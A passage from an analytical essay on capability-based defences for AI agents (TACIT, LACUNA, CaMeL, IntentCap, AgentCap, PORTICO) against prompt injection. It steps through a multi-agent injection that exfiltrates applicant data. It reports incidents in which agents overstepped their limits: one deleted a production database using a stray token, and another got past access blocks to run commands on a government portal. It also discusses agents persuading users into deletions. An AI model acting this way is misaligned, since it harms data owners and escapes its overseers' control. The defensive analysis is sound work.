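| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted attack | 3 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious request | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The planted attacks seldom worked even on plain text, so most of the evidence comes from 11 malicious requests. The zeros mainly confirm that the wrapper works as designed. None of the attacks described targets a bug in the compiler or library, where a determined attacker would look.

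Agents could still finish their work with the wrapper in place. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3 per cent with plain text. MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with wrapped secrets and 88.3 per cent with plain text. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score on plain text may be an artefact of the set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

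An obvious objection is that models have seen little Scala with capture checking and may write it badly. To test this, Odersky and colleagues compared agents that write Scala with agents that call tools in the usual way. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service, and they ran each of its tasks ten times:

| Model | Airline, usual tools | Airline, Scala | Retail, usual tools | Retail, Scala |
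|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The agents did slightly better with Scala in all six comparisons, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. Between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of their code needed correction, usually just once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent with Scala and 43.3 per cent without, a difference of five problems.

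These results answer the objection about unfamiliar code fairly well. They don't measure how hard it is to work with wrapped data, because the airline and retail tools return plain data.

### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's code a larger role by treating each of the agent's steps as a hole in a typed program. A programmer, or the model itself, writes a hole as `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result the program needs at that point. When the program reaches the hole, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it there, so the code can use only the variables, functions and capabilities in scope.

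```
var balance = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

Suppose `balance` is 100, and the model's code subtracts 50 from it and then returns the text "remaining: 50". The hole needs an integer, so the compiler rejects all of the code and `balance` stays at 100. Python would have done the subtraction before any check caught the mistake. The model receives the compiler's message and tries again. Code that compiles can still fail halfway through, for example if a network connection drops, and leave a task half done.

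The model's code can contain further holes, so an agent can divide a task into parts. These holes also make TACIT's wrapper more flexible. Normally the agent has to write the function for `map` without knowing what the secret contains. In LACUNA the function can contain a hole that a trusted local model fills after reading the secret, and the compiler still requires the new code to be pure.

The compiler's checks passed all of about 400 tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, LACUNA answered 27.1 per cent of questions correctly with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 26.2 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9.2 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini. The compiler rejected 8.6 per cent of the code. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they did not compare LACUNA with an ordinary agent on this benchmark.

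LACUNA did worse than an agent with ordinary tools on the customer-service test. With DeepSeek, it solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks, while the ordinary agent solved 90.0 per cent. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though the abstract describes the result as "on par". With Gemini, LACUNA solved 29.1 per cent and the ordinary agent 33.2 per cent. The compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of DeepSeek's code on the retail tasks. It rejected 3.2 per cent of Gemini's code on retail tasks and 89 per cent on telecom tasks.

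The objection about unfamiliar code is therefore stronger for LACUNA than for TACIT. Scala alone probably does not explain the difference, because TACIT's agents also wrote Scala and needed few corrections on the same kind of retail task. But the models differed, and Zhao and colleagues used small ones with reasoning switched off.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, controls what influences the agent's plan and where data may go. It develops an earlier design by Simon Willison in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the new system works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a report, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes:

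```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_reader("Which address is Bob's?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. For the second line, it gives the notes to the reading model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where the value came from and who may read it. Because `address` came from the notes, its tags show that.
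4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. For example, it might send the report only to a trusted address and otherwise ask the user.

If an attacker has put a false address in the notes, the reading model may return it. Willison's earlier design would then have sent the report to the attacker. The tags let CaMeL stop the email or ask the user first.

CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they are labels on data and do not let their holder do anything. They resemble military clearance levels more than references. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models them in a small formal language and proves that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted.

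The design requires somebody to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries about that work, and about users who approve every request because they are tired of being asked. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models also rules out tasks in which the untrusted text determines which actions are necessary. For example, if an agent is told to carry out the steps in an email, the planner would have to read the email.

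### Completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants attacks in the data an agent reads while it does office work, banking and similar tasks. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it and compared the results with CaMeL's, and Zhao and colleagues later added LACUNA. These are the shares of user tasks that each system completed:

| Model | Domain | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
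| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slack messages | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini-high | Office | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high | Slack messages | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini-high | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

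CaMeL and TACIT each let one attack through in about 1,900 trials, and LACUNA let eight through. TACIT's one failure was a technicality, since the agent booked the hotel that the user wanted. It also quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another hotel, and AgentDojo counts any mention of that hotel as a success for the attacker.

All three systems left many tasks unfinished. The comparison includes no undefended agent, so it is unclear how many of those failures the defences caused. With o4-mini-high, TACIT scored 28.5 points below CaMeL on office tasks and 21 points below it on Slack tasks, although Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' scores comparable.

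The wrapper may be part of the reason. If code inside `map` throws an exception, TACIT hides the error in case it reveals something secret. The agent then seems to have succeeded, but the user sees nothing.

Under TACIT's instructions for this test, agents should also keep functions inside `map` pure "when possible" and take care where they place final actions. This suggests that some tools with side effects worked inside `map`, contrary to the strict rule. If so, part of the protection came from keeping planted text away from the model that wrote the code, as in CaMeL.

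### What planted text can still change

In TACIT, the agent's main model reads ordinary web pages and files itself, and only secret data stays wrapped. A hostile page can therefore cause the agent to overwrite its output file with nonsense, because the agent has permission to write there. Such an agent resembles the deputy that Leslie described, which holds several capabilities and lets an outsider choose among them. Zhao and colleagues accept the same limit for LACUNA and note that it is consistent with the few attacks that succeeded in their test.

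CaMeL's planner never reads such pages, so they cannot add steps to the program, but they can still influence which planned steps run. If the program pays an invoice when the reading model labels it overdue, a false invoice can trigger the payment unless a policy blocks it.

Even this protection can fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack:

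1. An attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.
2. The database agent returned the data to the coordinating agent. Neither agent's planner read it, so both followed their original programs.
3. The coordinating agent's program put the summary into a message to the agent that handles notifications.
4. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the attacker's instruction and added the email.

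Each agent followed the rules, but the data lost its tags when it became part of a message. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of trials without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with the separate channels. They used no policies on data, so these figures measure only whether attackers could change the plan. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was smaller with more capable models.

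Odersky and colleagues expect TACIT to let an agent pass part of its access to another agent, with the compiler enforcing the limit, but they left a full test to future work.

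## Who decides what authority an AI agent gets, and what harm remains?

A type system can restrict an agent to the references in its scope, but somebody has to choose those references. In two incidents in 2026, agents used access that nobody had chosen to give them for the task.

### A token for changing domains

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

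1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the service, when it came across credentials that did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It searched for an API token, a string that a program sends to show that it may use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing website domains.
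4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which took nine seconds and deleted the production data.

The token worked for everything in the customer's account. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could also create tokens for one project or one environment, but that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says that nobody could restrict a token by environment or by operation.

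A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But it would not have suited Crane's purpose if the domains belonged to the production service, and a production token might still have allowed the deletion. An object that could only add and remove domains would have prevented the deletion in either case. Giving the agent access to fewer files would also have helped, because it would never have found the token.

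Crane asked the agent to explain. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and it isn't clear from the two companies' accounts how the agent chose that volume.

Railway later recovered the data and now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. The delay is a form of attenuation, since a token holder can schedule a deletion but can't destroy anything immediately.

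### A search for medical spending

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

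According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent ran commands on the server by submitting them through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and explained that the access took place during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that officials learned of the access almost three months afterwards.

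The agent needed published figures. A function that returned a chosen table would have supplied them without letting the agent send the server arbitrary text. A list of permitted websites would probably have failed, because the portal was an obvious source for the task and the attack went through its public interface. Giving the server's reporting component references only to the published tables would also have helped, because an intruder who took it over would have found little else to read.

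The published passages of the email describe what the agent did to the server. They don't show which tools it started with, what its instructions prohibited, or whether anyone meant it to have an open internet connection. An outsider can't tell from them whether OpenAI set no limit or the agent got around one.

### Does the agent's reason matter?

The PocketOS agent seems to have made a mistake, while the OpenAI agent seems to have pursued its assigned task after several refusals. Neither account mentions planted instructions, but an agent controlled by an attacker, or one with a goal of its own, could have sent the same requests. A token that did not permit deletion would have stopped `volumeDelete` whatever led the agent to call it.

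Why an agent takes a harmful action does matter for weaker safeguards. Crane complained that Railway never asked for confirmation. A prompt to type the volume's name might catch an agent that had confused two volumes, but an agent that meant to delete that volume could type the name. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself. The reason also affects how likely an agent is to get past a safeguard, because a mistaken agent may stop when an action fails, while one determined to reach a goal may try many variations until it finds a gap.

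Both agents obtained authority that nobody had given them, one from a file and the other through a flaw in a server. A more skilled agent can obtain more authority this way, so an arrangement that was safe with a weak model may be unsafe with a stronger one.

### Leases that a model drafts

Writing permissions by hand for every task would be slow, and a permanent list would be too broad for most tasks. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts the permissions and a fixed program approves or refuses them.

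In their example, a user asks an agent to copy tables from two PDF files into spreadsheets and create one issue, a kind of task report, in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. One of the PDFs contains a hidden instruction to use `attacker/repo` instead.

1. IntentCap labels each input by its source: the user, the workflow instructions, a tool's description, or the results of running tools.
2. It takes the upper limit on access from the user's explicit choices, here the two files and `org/proj`.
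3. A model drafts a lease, a short-lived grant for one action. This lease allows one new issue. Its repository field contains `org/proj` and points to the place in the user's request where that name appears.
4. The checker verifies that each field came from the source entitled to fill it and that the lease stays within the user's limit. The call then goes ahead and uses up the lease.

The checker refuses a lease for `attacker/repo` because nothing in the user's request supports it. The same rule applies if the agent accidentally mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. Text from the PDFs may still fill the body of the issue, so an attacker can influence what people read there.

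An attacker who fully controls the drafting model still can't widen the agent's access if the labels and the checker are correct. Some inputs are hard to label, such as a document the user pastes into a message. The prototype doesn't let such text fill fields that grant authority.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 recorded security-sensitive events from four agent benchmarks through the checker, and it accepted none that it should have refused. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94 per cent. When they merged only tool results with tool descriptions, it still wrongly accepted 43 per cent. Most of the protection therefore comes from distinguishing between sources. But they have yet to test attacks on a complete working agent or attackers who adapt to the labelling.

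IntentCap would probably have refused the PocketOS agent a lease for deleting a volume, since by Crane's account nobody had asked it to delete one. But the agent sent its request from a command line, where a check on ordinary tool calls would have missed it. IntentCap also turns leases into operating-system rules for files, programs and network connections, and those rules would have had to block the request.

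### Tokens checked at a gateway

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, leave the limits to a developer, who writes a policy before the agent starts. In their banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the payment and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be under quarantine, the tool must be in the catalogue, and protected details such as the recipient must not come solely from untrusted text. The policy must allow the declared purpose, and the agent's trust score must be high enough. The agent must also hold any permission that the policy requires first, here the one for checking the balance, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination.
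3. If every check succeeds, the engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and resource.
4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the signature, the expiry time, the remaining number of calls and the identity of the agent. It then forwards the request.

The model declares its own purpose, so a hostile model will declare one that the policy allows. The check on the recipient doesn't depend on the model's honesty. If an attacker's account number appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine refuses the payment.

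Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
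| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced AgentDojo task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write something, which a gateway in front of the tools cannot prevent. Others used details the policy did not protect or arrived through fields the policy had not marked as untrusted.

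The results depend on good policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and finalised them before the tests. A developer whose users might ask for anything would have less information to base policies on. The researchers also ran each setting only once and did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

The trust score creates its own risk, because an attacker who provokes a single refused request could stop an agent's payments without stealing anything. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, so it falls to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and goes into quarantine after the third. Each normal outcome closes only 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send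 money, so after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay anyone.

### Access that ends with the work

Crane's token outlasted the work he created it for. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem with PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. A task contract lists the files the agent can use from the start, the extra files it may request, and the events that end each extra grant.

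Suppose the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its tests.
2. It asks to read `notes/packaging.md`. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing that file.
4. The agent edits the file through the handles, and the tests pass.
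5. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of options.
6. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

PORTICO acts only on events such as a test it ran itself, a signal from the workflow system or a person's decision. The agent therefore cannot prolong a grant by claiming its work is unfinished, or close one by claiming success.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. The agent could then reread the file in all 10 runs without cancellation and in none with PORTICO. In six further cases, a model was told to misuse an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact a server. It succeeded in all six without cancellation and in none with it. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they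 follow almost directly from its design and don't measure how often agents misuse old access.

PORTICO's limits on access sometimes stopped the agent from finishing its task. On 37 coding tasks, run five times each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. With no extra grants, the success rate fell to 21 per cent. In a separate test on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that never cancelled grants succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had ended access too early, and sometimes the agent failed to ask for it again.

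Hiding cancelled handles might also discourage an agent from attempting forbidden actions, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts, compared with 84 when the agent could see every option. In another set, it blocked 48, compared with 39 when every option was visible.

### Permission tokens and object capabilities

All three systems use the word "capability", but they divide the decisions differently:

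| System | Who sets the limit | Who asks for access | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentCap | The user, by naming files and destinations | A model, by drafting a lease | Use of the lease, or its expiry |
| AgentCap | A developer, in a policy | The agent, for each call | A time limit, a number of calls or a low trust score |
| PORTICO | Whoever writes the task contract | The agent, from a list in the contract | A trusted event, such as a passing test |

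None of these is a full object-capability system like the one TACIT's agents write their programs in. An IntentCap lease, for example, is a record that the checker compares with the user's request. The agent still names a tool and a destination, and the checker decides whether to allow that combination.

AgentCap's tokens are closer to object capabilities, because nobody can forge them and an agent can pass on a weaker one. But they are still permission tokens, in that the agent names an action and the engine checks rules about who is asking and why. An agent can delegate only to types of agent that the policy approves, and the new token must cover the same action and resource. It can expire sooner or allow fewer calls, but an agent with access to a folder cannot make a token for one file in it. In an object-capability language, any programmer could restrict access to that one file by writing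 a small intermediary object.

PORTICO's handles come closest to object capabilities. A handle designates a file and permits its use, and the agent cannot guess one, much as a program in Dennis and Van Horn's design could use only the entries in its C-list. Cancelling a handle has the same effect as disabling a caretaker. But an agent gets handles only from the central contract, and it cannot build new objects around them or introduce one object to another.

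The distinction would have made little difference to the PocketOS deletion, since any of the three could have withheld the operation. It matters more when agents divide work among themselves in ways no policy author foresaw.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can misuse the access that its task requires. PORTICO has to let the agent edit `src/serialization.py`, and it can't distinguish a correct edit from one that adds a security hole. AgentCap's banking policy protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so an agent could pay the right person too much. A developer could protect the amount too, but no list of protected details can specify good judgement. Tests, review and the ability to undo an action have to deal with the remaining harm.

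Some permissions are safe separately but can be harmful together, such as reading customer records and sending email. AgentCap can forbid an agent to hold both at once, and its analysis tool checks for such pairs before the agent starts. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the tool found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden. It also found that two rules conflicted, so no agent could ever delete a customer.

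A ban on holding two permissions at the same time can fail to prevent a leak, because an agent can retain information after the token that gave access to it expires. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record, lets that token expire and then gets permission to send email. It never holds both permissions at once, but the record is still in its memory. The policy would have to take into account what the agent has read, as CaMeL's tags do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the tracking of information in an agent's long-term memory to future work.

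An agent can also get around its limits through people. An agent with no permission to delete anything can tell its user that a volume is corrupt and recommend deleting it. If the user complies, the agent has caused the deletion, and by Miller's definition its authority includes that effect. An agent that can send persuasive text to an administrator may therefore have nearly all of the administrator's authority, even if its own list of permissions is empty.

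Approval by a person is weak for a related reason. IntentCap takes approvals from the user, and PORTICO treats a person's decision as a trusted event that can open a grant, but neither can detect whether the person read the request. Tired users may approve every request, as Willison feared for CaMeL, and a boundary that depends on their approval then stops nothing. Like a powerbox, IntentCap reduces the number of questions by treating the user's choice of a file or repository as the grant. This works for actions the user thought of when making the request, but not for an unexpected step during a long task.

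### Markets of software agents

In these systems, a developer or user decides in advance what an agent may use. In 1988, Mark Miller and the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed instead that programs own resources, such as processor time and storage, and sell their use to other programs. They called this arrangement "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace, and described it in three papers for the collection *The Ecology of Computation*.

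Miller and Drexler adapted the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about national economies. No central planner knows how much every participant needs a resource, but prices let each participant act on what it knows. In a large computer system, each program likewise has more information about its own needs than the operating system does. Encapsulation would play the role of property law by preventing programs from taking each other's data or money, so a program that wanted either would have to offer something in return.

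*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, one of the three papers, works this out for two resources. Programs would bid for processor time, and each bid would rise automatically while the program waited, so even a low bidder would eventually get a turn. Objects would pay rent for the memory they occupied and pass the cost on to whoever held references to them. OCapN still has a problem with unused objects on different machines that refer to each other in a circle. Rent would solve this, because objects in the circle would have no outside customer and would run out of money and lose their storage.

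The participants did not have to be intelligent. A simple object could follow a fixed bidding rule or leave the bidding to a more capable program, so one set of rules covers participants ranging from a counter to an advanced AI system. The proposal has remained mostly a design, although public blockchains such as Ethereum charge programs for each step of computation.

A market can allocate processor time without anyone deciding what is good for the system as a whole. But it leaves the owner to decide who should be able to delete a database, and PocketOS's token was in effect an owner's careless grant of that authority. Prices could limit damage from overuse of a resource, but a single cheap request can do enormous harm.

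### Boundaries between people and AI

Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Miller extend this way of thinking to society in their 2022 book *Gaming the Future*. People with very different aims already cooperate without first agreeing on values, because each can refuse a deal and keep what they have. Property, contracts and computer security help make refusal effective. The book suggests that AI systems could join this arrangement, with many systems checking one another and none controlling the rest.

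The suggestion appeals to anyone unsure what an AI system wants. If the system cannot take what it needs, it has to trade for it, and a trade that either side can refuse should leave both better off. As with treating bugs and attacks alike, the boundary doesn't depend on knowing motives. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to write down a complete set of human values before building anything.

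However, object-capability security works because designers can remove every route between objects except references, and nobody can do that for the physical world. People share air, water and public debate, and an AI system could harm them through any of these without making them an offer. Boundaries can also fail inside computers, as when an agent found a way through the Medicare portal's public interface.

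Boundaries that protect AI systems as well as people could also interfere with oversight. Developers can now inspect an AI system's internal state, retrain it and switch it off. If the system had the same right to refuse as a human trading partner, it could refuse all three. If only people have that right, the arrangement is closer to ordinary control than to voluntary cooperation, and we need another explanation of how people keep that control.

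A boundary protects what people own, but it does not guarantee that anyone will want to buy their labour. If AI systems can do most work more cheaply, people without other assets could become poor through trade, even if everyone respects everyone else's property.

Consent is the hardest part to carry over from objects to people. An object consents to a request by running an operation in its code, and its programmer can analyse every possible request in advance. Consent protects a person only if they can judge the offer. Suppose an agent far more capable than Alice offers her a thousand trades, and each looks good to her. If the agent can predict prices and her reactions much better than she can, she may accept every trade and end up with nothing, without being forced to do anything. The law deals with smaller gaps between parties by letting children get out of many contracts and requiring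 professionals to disclose risks, but those rules depend on courts that can understand what the stronger party did.

Alice could use an AI adviser of her own, but she would then need to know that the adviser was competent and working for her, which is the original problem again. Several competing advisers would help if they made different mistakes, but they might run on the same model and share its faults, or cooperate against her if they benefited from it.

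A defender can fairly answer that the same difficulty affects every scheme in which people keep a say, including one where they approve an ordinary agent's requests. Alice can also refuse every offer without understanding any of them, which protects what she already has as long as the boundaries hold. But refusing harms her if she depends on those trades for food, medicine or work.
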